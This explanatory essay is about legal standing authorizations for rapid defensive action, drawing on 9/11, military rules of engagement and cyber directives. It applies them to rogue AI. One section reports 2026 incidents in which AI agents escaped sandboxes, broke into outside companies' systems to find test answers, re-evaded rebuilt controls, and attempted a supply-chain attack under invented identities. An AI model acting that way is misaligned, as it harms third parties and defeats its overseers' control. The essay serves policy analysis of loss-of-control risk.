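# Standing Legal Authority for Fast Defensive and Counter-Offensive Action, and What It Would Take to Cover a Rogue AI

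## What a standing authorization is and why speed calls for one

A standing authorization is legal permission, given in advance, to take a defined kind of action whenever a defined condition holds. The holder can act without further approval and explain the action afterward. Governments grant these authorizations where a threat could do its damage before officials could approve a response. Military commanders have them for self-defense, a few federal agencies have them for bringing down drones, and the US Department of Homeland Security has one for making other agencies disconnect their computers. A standing authorization might also cover an AI system that its developer no longer controls, but someone would have to draft one.

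Every standing authorization has five parts, even if its drafter left some of them unwritten. For example, a city might let its fire officers break into burning buildings. The holder of this permission is the officer in charge at the scene. The trigger, which must be met before the officer may act, is visible smoke or flame. The permitted acts include breaking doors and flooding rooms, but not reading the owner's letters. The reach, meaning whose property and what territory the permission covers, is any building within the city limits, whoever owns it. The review comes after the fire instead of before the entry, and might include a written report and a claim for damages if the officer mistook steam for smoke. A drafter who loosens one part usually has to tighten another. If officers may enter on a hunch, they should be permitted fewer acts or be held to account for more afterwards.

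It also helps to keep apart a legal power, a delegation and an order. A legal power is what the constitution or a statute lets an official do. A delegation hands the decision to use that power to someone lower down. An order tells a particular person to use it now, against a particular target. An official can hold a power and delegate nothing, and then every use waits until that official picks up the phone. A delegation can exist on paper while the people below have no idea they hold it. An order can leave the top and never arrive. A standing authorization makes the delegation early, with conditions attached, so that no order has to come down on the day. (A legislature can do it in one go, by creating a power and naming a junior holder in the same statute.)

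### The shoot-down order of September 11, 2001

On the morning of September 11, 2001, the government had the power to shoot down a commercial aircraft but had not delegated it. According to the 9/11 Commission, air defense planners had understood until then that only the president or the secretary of defense could give the military that order.

Under the written procedure, even a request for an escort began with an air traffic controller telling a supervisor, who told managers all the way up to the headquarters of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A coordinator there called the Pentagon's command center, which asked the office of the secretary of defense, and an approval then went down through the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD). The procedure assumed that a hijacked aircraft would be easy to identify and that there would be time for these steps.

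Controllers in Boston skipped it and directly telephoned the Northeast Air Defense Sector (NEADS), the NORAD unit responsible for that airspace. Their call gave the military its longest warning of the morning. The NEADS commander asked his superior, General Larry Arnold, for permission to launch fighters. Arnold recalled telling him to "go ahead and scramble them, and we'll get authorities later."

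| Flight | NEADS first hears of it | Crash | Warning of the hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:37:52 | 8:46:40 | Nine minutes |
| United 175 | 9:03 | 9:03:11 | None |
| American 77 | 9:34, as a missing aircraft | 9:37:46 | None; a minute or two to react to an unidentified aircraft near the White House |
| United 93 | 10:07 | 10:03:11 | None; it had already crashed |

United 93 is the clearest example of the harm that having to ask first can do. FAA headquarters had heard about the hijacking by 9:34. Two minutes later, controllers in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighters and offered to call a nearby base themselves. The FAA's national command center replied that people well above them had to make that decision. At 9:49, the command center asked headquarters whether to request fighters, and the official on the line said everybody had just left the room. Nobody at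 headquarters ever asked the military for help with the flight.

Permission to shoot also moved slowly. President Bush and Vice President Cheney both remembered agreeing on it by telephone. The Commission found no document recording the call but placed it before the 10:10 to 10:15 window, when a military aide told Cheney that a hijacked aircraft was 80 miles from Washington and Cheney authorized fighters to engage it. The aircraft was United 93, which had already crashed in Pennsylvania; the Secret Service had been following its projected path. Bush confirmed the authorization in a call at 10:18, and it reached NEADS by instant message at 10:31. NEADS did not pass it to the pilots, because the sector's commander did not know what it implied and two of his officers were unsure what the pilots should do with it. Shortly after 10:10, NEADS had told the pilots over Washington that they had no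 clearance to shoot, and the only orders they ever got were to identify aircraft by type and tail number. At 10:39 Cheney mistakenly told Defense Secretary Rumsfeld that the pilots had the shoot-down instruction.

Other pilots did have permission to fire. The Secret Service, relaying what one of its agents described as the vice president's wishes, had asked the Air National Guard at Andrews Air Force Base for fighters. The general in command there sent up jets from 10:42 onward "weapons free", which leaves the decision to shoot to the lead pilot. Bush and Cheney told the Commission that they had not known of these aircraft, and it found no evidence that NORAD headquarters knew either. So two sets of armed fighters circled the same city, one without permission to fire because an order had not reached its pilots, and the other free to fire under a delegation of the president's power that he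 did not know existed.

A standing authorization would have changed little for the first three aircraft, because the military's main problem was lack of warning. The fighters sent after American 11, for example, took off at 8:53, after the flight had hit the tower. Only United 93 tests whether standing permission would have helped. The Commission estimated that, if the passengers had not fought back, the aircraft would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23. Permission reached NEADS eight minutes after the end of that window. If the sector had already held permission, it would still have had to find the aircraft and get fighters to it within 6 to 16 minutes, but it would not have had to wait for an answer.

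The same record also gives reasons for caution about acting fast. At about 10:30, officials in the White House shelter heard that another hijacked aircraft was five to ten miles away, and Cheney again authorized shooting down what turned out to be a medical evacuation helicopter. Earlier, the military had launched fighters to intercept American 11, which had already crashed, and had sent others after a Delta flight that had not been hijacked. Advance permission would have moved the decision closer to the people watching the radar screens, but they were working from the same bad reports.

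The FAA's command center did better with decisions it could reverse. At 9:25, while executives at headquarters were still discussing a nationwide ban on takeoffs, it ordered one. At 9:42 its operations manager, Ben Sliney, gave an unprecedented order for every aircraft in the country to land, and about 4,500 landed safely. Grounding an airliner by mistake delays its passengers by a day. The limited harm from such mistakes is a good reason to let junior people take reversible steps on thin evidence, and to require better evidence or a more senior decision-maker for irreversible ones.

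### The AI containment failures of summer 2026

In July and August 2026, several organizations disclosed that AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) had acted against outsiders during tests of their hacking ability. In the most serious case, OpenAI agents running with reduced safeguards escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. The evaluation group METR counted about 700 agents in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

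Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its own AI-assisted monitoring flagged it, and its staff closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked credentials and reported the matter to law enforcement. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the agents first acted on July 9 and last acted on July 13, after the security team had cut their network access. When Hugging Face went public on July 16, it still did not know whose AI was responsible.

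OpenAI had earlier chances to act. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team saw agents reaching the internet in late May, but that the leaders who later handled the response did not grasp what that meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and that on-call staff investigated and let the test continue. In early July the company rebuilt the internal service that the agents had been abusing and restarted its tests, but the agents were back on the internet by July 8. OpenAI did not begin stopping the test runs until July 19, after another alert. It made the connection to Hugging Face on July 20 and announced it on July 21. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible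 when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) later updated its July 21 notice to say that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model involved.

Owning their machines gave both companies all the authority they needed for what they did. Hugging Face could lock the agents out of its own clusters, but it had no authority over the machines they ran on, which belonged to a company it had not identified. From July 13 to July 19, the agents turned back to OpenAI's internal network and gained administrator control of a research cluster there. Only OpenAI had both the right and the means to stop them, but during those six days it had not understood that they needed to be stopped.

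OpenAI's announcement prompted its competitor Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published July 30. The company began the review on July 23 and halted all its hacking tests the same day. By July 24 it had found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into the real systems of outside organizations, the earliest in April. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them. Anthropic notified the victims on July 27, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. The earliest intrusion therefore went undetected for about three months, and no person interrupted any of the three while it was under way. A public software registry automatically removed a malicious package that one model had published, but 15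 real systems had already run it. In another case the model concluded that its target was real and stopped, while an older model reached the same conclusion and continued.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, was the quickest of the three. It had given its agents internet access on purpose, so they did not escape, but between July 25 and July 28 some of them targeted real people and organizations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), dated August 4, the alert came on the morning of July 28 and AISI ended every test run within an hour. By the time of the alert, the agents had been active for up to three days. In the most serious episode, an agent invented several identities and tried to get malicious code into a public software project. A human maintainer refused the code. A 24-year-old student in Texas had warned the maintainer about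 it, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). GitHub, the platform that hosted the project, confirmed a breach of its terms of service and suspended the agent's account.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns against treating these cases alike, because OpenAI had a containment failure, Anthropic had a configuration error and AISI had neither, so each needs a different fix. For someone drafting an authorization, the causes matter less than who intervened. In the published accounts, everyone who stopped anything owned the machines, ran the platform or maintained the code. AISI is a public body, but it was shutting down its own tests. None of the accounts describes an official using a legal power to halt somebody else's system.

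Such a power may be unnecessary when someone can identify the operator, the operator is willing to shut its agents down, and its off switch still works. Each operator began shutting its agents down on the day it understood what was happening, and nearly all the delay was in noticing the problem, much as it had been in 2001. But Hugging Face could not identify the operator for a week. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, counts Meta among the companies that had a serious containment failure that summer, and wants defined government response capabilities in place before the next major incident. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that members of Congress had a shutdown bill ready two days after OpenAI's announcement.

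### Rogue AI and loss of control

A rogue AI is an AI system that both pursues goals its developer and operator did not intend and acts outside their control. This excludes a system that attacks a hospital because its operator told it to, since that system is a tool of crime and police can already arrest the operator. It also excludes a system that has unintended goals but stays where its developer put it, which is a problem for the developer.

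Loss of control here means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer reliably direct, contain or stop it. Other definitions also include the consequences. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study that the British government commissioned, defines it as a failure of oversight "leading to unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences." That definition is reasonable for planning, but an authorization based on it might not take effect until the damage had begun. The study also found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

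In a briefing for a January 2026 debate, the House of Lords Library drew on the International AI Safety Report to describe two ways of losing control of an AI system. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising proper oversight because the system's decisions come too fast or because they trust it too much. In active loss of control, the system undermines their oversight. The Library reported that experts agreed AI systems could not yet do this, but the summer's incidents put that in doubt. Anthropic's cases look mostly passive, because nobody was watching closely and for much of the time the models mistook the real internet for part of the exercise. OpenAI's agents worked around the controls meant to isolate them, and did it again after the company rebuilt the service. OpenAI could no longer contain them, although it could still end the runs once it decided to.

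Whether any of these systems was rogue in the full sense depends on its goals, which are hard to determine. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass the test they were given, though some adopted goals from one another. A week after its alert, AISI had the records but still could not say when its agents had understood that they were acting in the real world. An official with minutes to decide will know even less, so a trigger for action against a rogue AI cannot depend on proof of the system's goals.

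## Recognizing an attack: hostile act and hostile intent in military self-defense

Every US military commander has standing authorization to use force in self-defense. The Standing Rules of Engagement (CJCSI 3121.01B), an instruction that the secretary of defense approves and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues, set the terms. Rules of engagement are orders on when and how military forces may use force. Commanders usually get further rules for a particular mission, but the standing rules always apply, so a captain who has lost contact with headquarters still knows what is allowed.

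The current text dates from June 13, 2005. Parts of it are secret, but the Department of Defense (2023) released a redacted copy under the Freedom of Information Act. Colonel Gary Corn (2016), who helped draft a Pentagon revision, described it as still pending in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?* The revision does not seem to have been issued since. After Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth attacked "stupid rules of engagement" in a 2025 speech to U.S. generals and admirals, Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's War with the Rules of Engagement* gave 2005 as the date of the last update. *Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (March 2026) still treated the 2005 instruction as the baseline.

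The rules are permissive, meaning that a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic that has not been specifically restricted. They cover operations abroad, as well as air and sea missions in defense of the United States itself. For most other work inside the country, the military follows the Standing Rules for the Use of Force. Those rules include the same right of self-defense, but any weapon or tactic they do not approve requires the defense secretary's permission.

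### A commander's decision, step by step

Suppose an unidentified aircraft is flying toward a US warship in international waters. If it fires a missile, it has committed a hostile act, so the captain may shoot back. Under the rules, a hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people or property those forces have orders to protect. It also includes force used directly to stop US forces from doing their job, such as recovering their own personnel.

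The harder case is an aircraft that has not fired. The captain may still shoot first if it shows hostile intent, which is the threat of an imminent use of force. Despite the name, this definition does not require the captain to know what the pilot wants. Under the sections on sea and air operations, commanders are to judge hostile intent from intelligence, the political and military situation and the other side's technical capabilities. The sections include examples of suspicious behavior, most of which the Pentagon blacked out, and a warning that no list of actions will define hostile intent in every case.

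Under the US rules, "imminent" "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous." Anyone at any level may decide that an attack is imminent, based on all the facts known to US forces at the time. NATO defines the term more narrowly in its own rules of engagement. According to Corn, the alliance requires an imminent attack to be "manifest, instant, and overwhelming," but separate NATO rules let commanders target people whose hostile intent falls short of that.

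The next requirement, necessity, adds little, because under the rules a hostile act or hostile intent is enough to make force necessary. It mainly limits how long force is permitted, which is only while the other side keeps attacking or threatening to attack. A commander may pursue a retreating force only on the same condition. Proportionality then limits how much force the captain may use. The response may be more intense than the attack, but its nature, duration and scope should not exceed what is needed to respond decisively. The captain should also give a warning and a chance to withdraw when time and circumstances permit, though *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in a handbook for military lawyers, notes that de-escalation is not a requirement.

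Once a senior authority declares a force hostile, US forces may attack its members without first identifying a hostile act or hostile intent. The handbook describes this as a shift "from conduct to status." A sleeping enemy soldier is a lawful target, though one who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight is not. The declaration can cover any civilian, paramilitary or military force, as well as terrorists. A classified appendix lists the officials who may make it.

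Who may act in self-defense depends on whom they are defending.

| Kind of self-defense | Who or what it protects | Who may invoke it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | The service member and other US forces nearby | The service member, unless the unit commander has limited it |
| Unit | The unit and other US forces nearby | The unit commander, who has both a right and an obligation to do so |
| National | The United States, its forces and, in certain circumstances, US persons, their property and US commercial assets | Unit commanders, as a classified appendix authorizes |
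| Collective | Designated foreign forces, foreign nationals and their property | Only the president or the secretary of defense can authorize it |

A higher headquarters can restrict what a commander does to accomplish a mission, but according to the handbook, those restrictions never limit the commander's right to defend the unit. That right does not extend to defending a distant private company. If someone attacks an American firm with no US forces nearby, the only relevant entry in the table is national self-defense, which only a commander who holds that authority can use.

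### Stark and Vincennes

Two incidents in the Persian Gulf, 14 months apart, show how this judgment can fail in opposite directions. On May 17, 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. Stark's radar had picked up the aircraft about ten minutes before the missiles hit. The ship never fired, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*.

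The crew had reasons to think the aircraft was harmless to them. Iraq was practically an ally, and its air force had flown 330 such missions in the previous nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them American warships, according to a U.S. Naval Institute account. The formal investigation, led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, nevertheless found that the rules had been good enough. They allowed Stark to warn the aircraft and then defend itself "without absorbing the first hit" (quoted in Corn). The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff endorsed the findings in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Attack on the USS Stark* (1987). The Navy reprimanded the captain and the weapons officer, and both left the service.

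On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 about seven minutes after the airliner took off, killing all 290 people on board. Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats, and the airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the aircraft as a possible threat and deciding to fire. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the airliner had been climbing steadily inside its assigned airway and transmitting a civilian identification code. The ship's recordings showed this, but crew members told the captain that a fighter was descending toward them. The investigators thought that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major role, and they did not blame the captain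 for acting on what his crew told him.

Both captains had authority to fire at an aircraft showing hostile intent, so the definitions were not the main problem in either case. Stark's crew took the aircraft for a routine flight because hundreds of similar flights had been routine, while Vincennes' crew, in the middle of a battle, took theirs for an attacker. According to Corn, the military gave commanders stronger self-defense authority after Stark, and in October 1988 the Joint Chiefs modified the rules again because the two ships had applied them inconsistently. Changing the definitions can make people quicker or slower to fire, but that mostly exchanges one kind of mistake for the other. To make fewer of both, the people deciding need better information, or a way to check it in the minutes they have.

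The Stark case also shows how a status rule can go wrong. Iran had declared part of the Gulf off limits to foreign ships, and Iraq treated any ship inside that zone as hostile. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the Iraqi pilot felt sure his target was inside the zone, but American tracking data placed Stark 10 to 15 nautical miles outside it. Iraq's rule required the pilot to judge only where the ship was, not what it was doing, and according to the American data he got the location wrong.

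### Corn's case against the merged rules

Corn, the top lawyer at US Cyber Command when he published his critique, objects to the legal theory behind the self-defense rules and traces it to the Cold War. The Joint Chiefs issued the first version of the rules in 1981 for ships at sea, mainly to protect aircraft carriers from a surprise Soviet strike. An attack on a carrier is an attack on the nation, so it made sense to base the hostile act and hostile intent tests on a nation's right to defend itself under the United Nations Charter. In 1994 the Pentagon issued rules for all its forces and kept the same tests. A soldier guarding food after an earthquake now applies a standard designed for a naval confrontation between superpowers. If a hungry crowd rushes the soldier, Corn argues, nobody has attacked the United States as a state, so the Charter is irrelevant.

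Corn sees two bad effects. One is that the loose national idea of "imminent" has spread to individual soldiers. In the second battle of Fallujah in 2004, Marines' orders declared no force hostile and allowed them to fight only in self-defense. But the orders also treated anyone openly carrying a weapon in the area as showing hostile intent, unless there was evidence to the contrary, and allowed Marines to attack them. This brought status targeting back under the name of self-defense. Corn accepts that most such attacks in Iraq and Afghanistan were lawful on other grounds, because the laws of war allow attacks on people taking part in the fighting, but he worries about the habit. Soldiers of the 82nd Airborne Division arrived in Haiti for earthquake relief in 2010 with what one military lawyer described to him as an overly aggressive view of self-defense, learned in Afghanistan.

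The other effect is a belief that self-defense is a personal right that no commander can limit. Corn's example is Lieutenant Michael Behenna, who took a detainee into the Iraqi desert for an unauthorized interrogation, threatened him at gunpoint and shot him dead. Behenna claimed self-defense, saying the man had lunged for the gun. A military appeals court held that he had lost that right by first assaulting the man. Thirty-seven retired generals and admirals urged the Supreme Court to overturn the conviction, arguing that no one in a combat zone should automatically forfeit self-defense by acting without authorization. Corn thinks their argument shows how far the confusion has gone. Under what he calls public authority, service members carry weapons and use force on behalf of the state, so the state decides how much force they may use, within domestic law and human rights law.

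The present rules also have serious defenders. The international lawyer Yoram Dinstein holds that all self-defense by armed forces is national self-defense, and that a unit returning fire differs only in scale from a whole military responding. Soldiers need a test they can remember under fire, and one test for every situation is easier to teach than several. Restrictive rules can also get people killed. After a truck bomb killed 241 American service members in Beirut in 1983, a Pentagon commission concluded that the rules of engagement had contributed to a mindset that left the force less ready for a terrorist attack. The 2005 revision had already addressed part of Corn's complaint by letting commanders limit self-defense by individual members of their units.

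Corn is more convincing on where the authority comes from than on what soldiers should do differently. The state could keep hostile act and hostile intent as the tests while making clear that they limit a power it has delegated. The source of authority would matter especially for an official acting against a rogue AI. That official would usually be protecting somebody else's computers, would be in no personal danger, and so could not rely on an inherent right to survive. Any permission would have to come from the text of the authorization.

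### The attempt to extend the rules to cyberattacks

The 2005 rules have a section on attacks through computer networks. Its unredacted parts mention identifying the source of a hostile act and affecting "intermediary and adversary systems temporarily and minimally." An intermediary system is a machine that an attack passes through, and its owner may not know about the attack. The Pentagon blacked out the conditions for such actions, including who may order them.

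US Cyber Command began work in 2010 and soon wanted clearer authority. *Doctrine to Establish Rules of Engagement Against Cyber Attacks* (Miles, 2011) reports that its commander, General Keith Alexander, described the gaps to reporters in October 2011. The law of armed conflict allows a reasonable and proportional defense against a physical attack, but Alexander said it was unclear whether that included shutting down a computer network, even one that an attacker had taken over and meant to use for destruction. If it did, policymakers still had to decide whether the FBI, the National Security Agency, the military, the internet provider or someone else could do it.

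By the following summer, the Pentagon had proposed new rules, which Nakashima (2012) described in *Pentagon Seeks to Expand Rules of Engagement for Cyber-Specialists*. At the time, the military could block malicious software only inside its own networks or at their edges. The new rules would have let Cyber Command act on private computers, at home or abroad, if reliable intelligence showed that a threat was imminent and could have certain consequences, such as deaths, severe injuries or damage to national security. A Pentagon official said the idea was "stopping the bleeding," not retaliation. Some officials thought the conditions were so strict that nobody would ever use the power. Alexander had said that even then, shutting down a server in another country would probably need the president's permission.

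Earlier attempts had failed because the Justice Department did not want a precedent for military action on domestic networks, and the State Department feared that the military might accidentally disrupt a server in a friendly country. The 2012 version was narrower than the military had first wanted. It was part of the same overhaul of the standing rules that Corn described as unfinished four years later. Cyber Command eventually got more freedom through a presidential delegation instead.

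Both objections would apply to a rogue AI. An agent that has spread to rented servers in several countries is running mostly on the property of people who have done nothing wrong. The consequences test from 2012 is still useful because it is based on what an intrusion could do and can be applied without knowing who is behind it.

### An AI system as the attacker

Which rules apply depends first on where the AI is running. If a rogue AI is running in a Virginia data center, the Standing Rules of Engagement mostly do not apply, because inside the United States they cover only air and sea defense. The domestic rules would allow a unit to defend itself but would not give it general permission to disable a private company's machines. The rest of this section therefore matters most for systems running abroad, or as a model for a separate authorization.

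Under the definition, breaking into a computer is a hostile act only if it involves an attack or other use of force. The clause about impeding a military mission also requires force. An agent that opened a dam's floodgates or shut down a hospital's ventilators would very likely meet the definition, because people could die as they would in a bombing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for test answers. They caused real trouble but put nobody in physical danger, and the company was neither a military unit nor an obvious candidate for national self-defense. Cases in between are much harder to classify. For example, an agent that wipes a military supply database impedes a mission without physical damage, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether it used force.

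Self-copying is even further from the definition. Copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an outside server may be theft or trespass, but the copying itself injures no one. It does make whatever the model does next harder to stop, because one copy on a known server is easier to switch off than a thousand copies on unknown ones. A defender who waits for a use of force may therefore act too late. The rules can cover self-copying only as evidence of hostile intent, and only if an attack also seems imminent. This leaves a gap, and stretching "imminent" to fill it would repeat what Corn objects to in Fallujah.

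Hostile intent looks like the worst fit for an AI system, though the definition helps a little, because a commander has to find only a threat of force and does not have to prove the system's goals. But commanders normally judge threats partly by signs that an AI system lacks. An enemy pilot has a flag, a base and a government that issues statements and can be asked to recall the aircraft. An AI agent may be using stolen credentials that make it look like an ordinary customer. Past behavior may also mislead, as it did on Stark, since an agent can make thousands of harmless connections before a damaging one.

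That leaves capability and conduct as evidence. The developer may be able to say what a model can do, and network records may show what it has done. Gaining control of equipment that could kill people and disabling the alarms is better evidence of a threat than anything an agent writes about its plans. An agent's response to being stopped is also evidence. One that keeps finding new routes after its operator has closed the old ones resembles a pilot who hears a warning and keeps coming. OpenAI's agents did roughly this when they got back onto the internet in July. But silence after a warning may only mean that the warning never got through, as Flight 655 showed. An agent may likewise mistake a blocked connection for an ordinary fault and try another because it was trained to finish its task.

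The Pentagon sometimes settles such questions in advance by listing conduct that counts as a threat. Guidance that Hegseth signed in late 2025 treats unauthorized drone surveillance of a designated facility as a threat, according to Breaking Defense (2026), so a base commander does not have to guess why the drone is there. A similar list for AI systems could include using credentials after their owner has revoked them or seizing control of safety equipment. The list would save time, but every item would also cover some innocent behavior, so a list that permits destructive responses should be shorter than one that permits only a temporary block.

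The rules also raise a question about defending equipment when no person is in danger. Lin (2016), in *Drones and the Standing Rules of Engagement Regarding Self-Defense*, considered an armed drone that an anti-aircraft radar is tracking to fire on it. A pilot in a crewed aircraft might have the right to destroy the radar. Lin asked whether the drone's operator, who is in no danger, would have the same right, but did not answer. The same question would arise if a rogue AI attacked a military server with nobody near it.

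A less noticed passage on distressed, hijacked and derelict aircraft may be more useful for rogue AI than the hostile intent test. Before firing on an aircraft, a commander must consider whether it is in distress, hijacked, or derelict, with nobody in control. A separate instruction covers hijacked and derelict aircraft. A rogue AI is in a similar position, since it may be dangerous even though its owner is innocent and no enemy is directing it. An authorization built on the same idea would depend on whether anyone still has control and what harm is likely, and would not require classifying the system as an enemy.

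Declaring a model hostile would be quicker, but the category does not fit well. The definition covers forces and terrorists, and software is neither. Even if a lawyer could get past that, many copies of a popular model may be running at once, all with the same weights, and one may be attacking a power company while others translate letters or help doctors write notes. Status can justify attacking a soldier because he belongs to an army even while asleep, but a copy that is translating letters has taken no part in the other copy's attack.

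However, one copy's attack is some evidence about the others, because identical weights tend to produce similar behavior in similar circumstances. The same isn't true of a company's customers when one of them commits a crime. That evidence could justify inspecting every copy or asking the developer to pause the model. It does not justify destroying every copy, because behavior also depends heavily on circumstances. OpenAI's agents, for example, were running with reduced safeguards and had instructions to hack.

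A declaration could instead cover only certain copies, such as those running on particular machines, under particular stolen accounts, or outside the custody of the developer and its customers. The custody criterion works reasonably well for a model whose developer keeps the weights secret, because any copy found elsewhere has escaped or been stolen. It fails for models whose weights anyone may download, since a copy on a stranger's server is then ordinary. Machine addresses have the same weakness as the Iraqi exclusion zone, because an address may be wrong, or the agent may have moved on and someone else may now be using it.

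The response therefore matters as much as the label. Under the standing rules' section on defending satellites, commanders should prefer "localized, reversible, temporary effects" and avoid harmful interference with assets that belong to non-hostile parties. This is a sensible default for machines that share their surroundings with other people's property. Cutting one server's network connection for an hour would fit that default, but wiping every machine that holds a copy of the model would not.

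## Choosing who decides: the 2018 delegation of US military cyber operations

In 2012, General Alexander expected to need the president's permission to shut down a server in another country. Since 2018, the defense secretary has been able to approve some such operations without asking the White House each time. President Trump made the change that August by replacing one secret directive with another, and two supporting provisions became law the same month.

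The change applied to cyber effects operations, which manipulate, disrupt, degrade or destroy computer systems or the data on them. Spying that leaves the target working normally mostly falls under separate rules.

### Approval under the 2012 directive

President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20) in October 2012 and kept it secret. The Guardian published it in June 2013 after getting a copy from Edward Snowden, according to *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* (2025), a history by the privacy group EPIC.

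Suppose that in 2013 Cyber Command wanted to disable a server in Germany that hackers were using against American banks. Under the White House directive *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, the defense secretary first had to judge whether the operation was likely to have "significant consequences," which included deaths, significant property damage, serious economic harm to the United States, significant retaliation and serious damage to foreign policy. If any of these was likely, only the president could approve the operation. Even an operation that hurt nobody could therefore need the president's approval because it might anger an ally.

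The government next needed Germany's consent, because it had to get permission from any country where it expected effects and any country hosting the machines it would use. It could act without permission if an approved military action allowed it, if it was acting in self-defense and gave notice afterward, or if the president made an exception.

Cyber Command's planners also had to coordinate with the State, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. A working group considered policy questions, and those it couldn't resolve could go up through three more levels to a committee of cabinet members. The officials weighed factors including the intelligence that might be lost, the risk of retaliation, the effect on the internet's stability and the precedent for other countries. The directive set deadlines for writing plans and procedures but none for deciding on an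 operation.

PPD-20 also contained a standing authorization, which its critics seldom mentioned. If there was no time to reach the president, the defense secretary could order an "Emergency Cyber Action" against an imminent threat or an ongoing attack, as could other department heads who already had suitable legal powers. The action had to be necessary in self-defense, to prevent imminent deaths or damage of lasting national importance, and was allowed only if ordinary network defense and law enforcement were inadequate or too slow. It also had to be nonlethal, no larger or longer than necessary, and unlikely to have significant consequences. Whoever ordered the action had to report to the president as soon as feasible. Under further conditions, the power extended to computers inside the United States.

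That trigger did not depend on who the attacker was. The department head had to establish the danger and the lack of time, and the directive separately called for reasonable efforts to identify the adversary. This design suited a threat of unknown origin better than some later laws did.

### A dispute over servers in friendly countries

Operation Glowing Symphony, in November 2016, showed how the ordinary process could delay an attack that everyone involved supported in principle. A Cyber Command task force planned to take over the accounts that Islamic State used to run its online media, lock out the administrators and delete their material. Much of that material was on commercial servers outside the war zone.

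The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the CIA, the State Department and the FBI wanted to notify the governments of countries where the servers were, while Pentagon officials thought this unnecessary. The White House had some of those governments notified. The Pentagon has not said how much delay the dispute caused.

Cyber Command judged the operation a success in its own reviews, later released in redacted form, but The New York Times reported in 2017 that much of the deleted material had reappeared or moved to other servers. Both accounts could be right, since an organization that has to keep rebuilding its website has less time to make videos.

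Critics of PPD-20 said its process delayed operations for no good reason. Its defenders said it made officials think through the repercussions of an attack. Glowing Symphony supports both sides. The process did cause delay, but officials had reason to consider what a friendly government would think if it found American military hackers in a local company's machines.

### What the 2018 memorandum changed

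Trump's replacement directive, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), remains classified. The fullest official description is one sentence by the Pentagon's top lawyer, Ney (2020), in *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations*. Ney wrote that the memorandum allows the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defense secretary for "time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace."

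Some public evidence also indicates the delegation's upper limit. Chesney (2020), in *The Pentagon's General Counsel on the Law of Military Operations in Cyberspace*, noted earlier indications that the delegation covers actions that fall below a use of force and would not cause death, destruction or significant economic impacts. In his speech, Ney may have added the condition that the operation be time-sensitive. Chesney pointed out that nobody outside the government knows how strictly officials read that phrase, or whether it describes the whole memorandum.

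A Joint Staff official described the delegation as covering cyber effects operations "for a particular mission," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). A 2019 law on notifying Congress distinguishes the powers the president delegates to the secretary from the "concepts of operations" the secretary approves under them. Each notice must list the permitted activities, the military objectives and the countries where the military may act. So the president seems to approve a type of mission, the secretary approves a plan for it, and Cyber Command then carries out operations within the plan without needing the president's approval for each server.

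NSPM-13 was only a partial break with PPD-20. The old directive called for policy decisions broad enough to guide later proposals with similar risks, and the new process still involves other agencies. Grant Schneider, then the federal government's information security chief, called the new process "far more streamlined" but still deliberative, according to WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded 'operational success,' Federal CISO says*. The main difference seems to be that the defense secretary can now settle a disagreement, at least within a mission the president has already delegated, whereas under PPD-20 it could keep rising toward the president.

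The public does not know which missions presidents have delegated, how far down the secretary may pass the decision, or what another agency can do if it objects. Congress waited more than 17 months to see the memorandum. After reading it, Representative Jim Langevin, a Democrat who worked on cyber policy, said he was "more confident" that it contained the necessary checks, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Receives Long-Awaited Memorandum from White House on Cyber Policy*. His assessment is reassuring, but outsiders cannot verify it.

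### Persistent engagement

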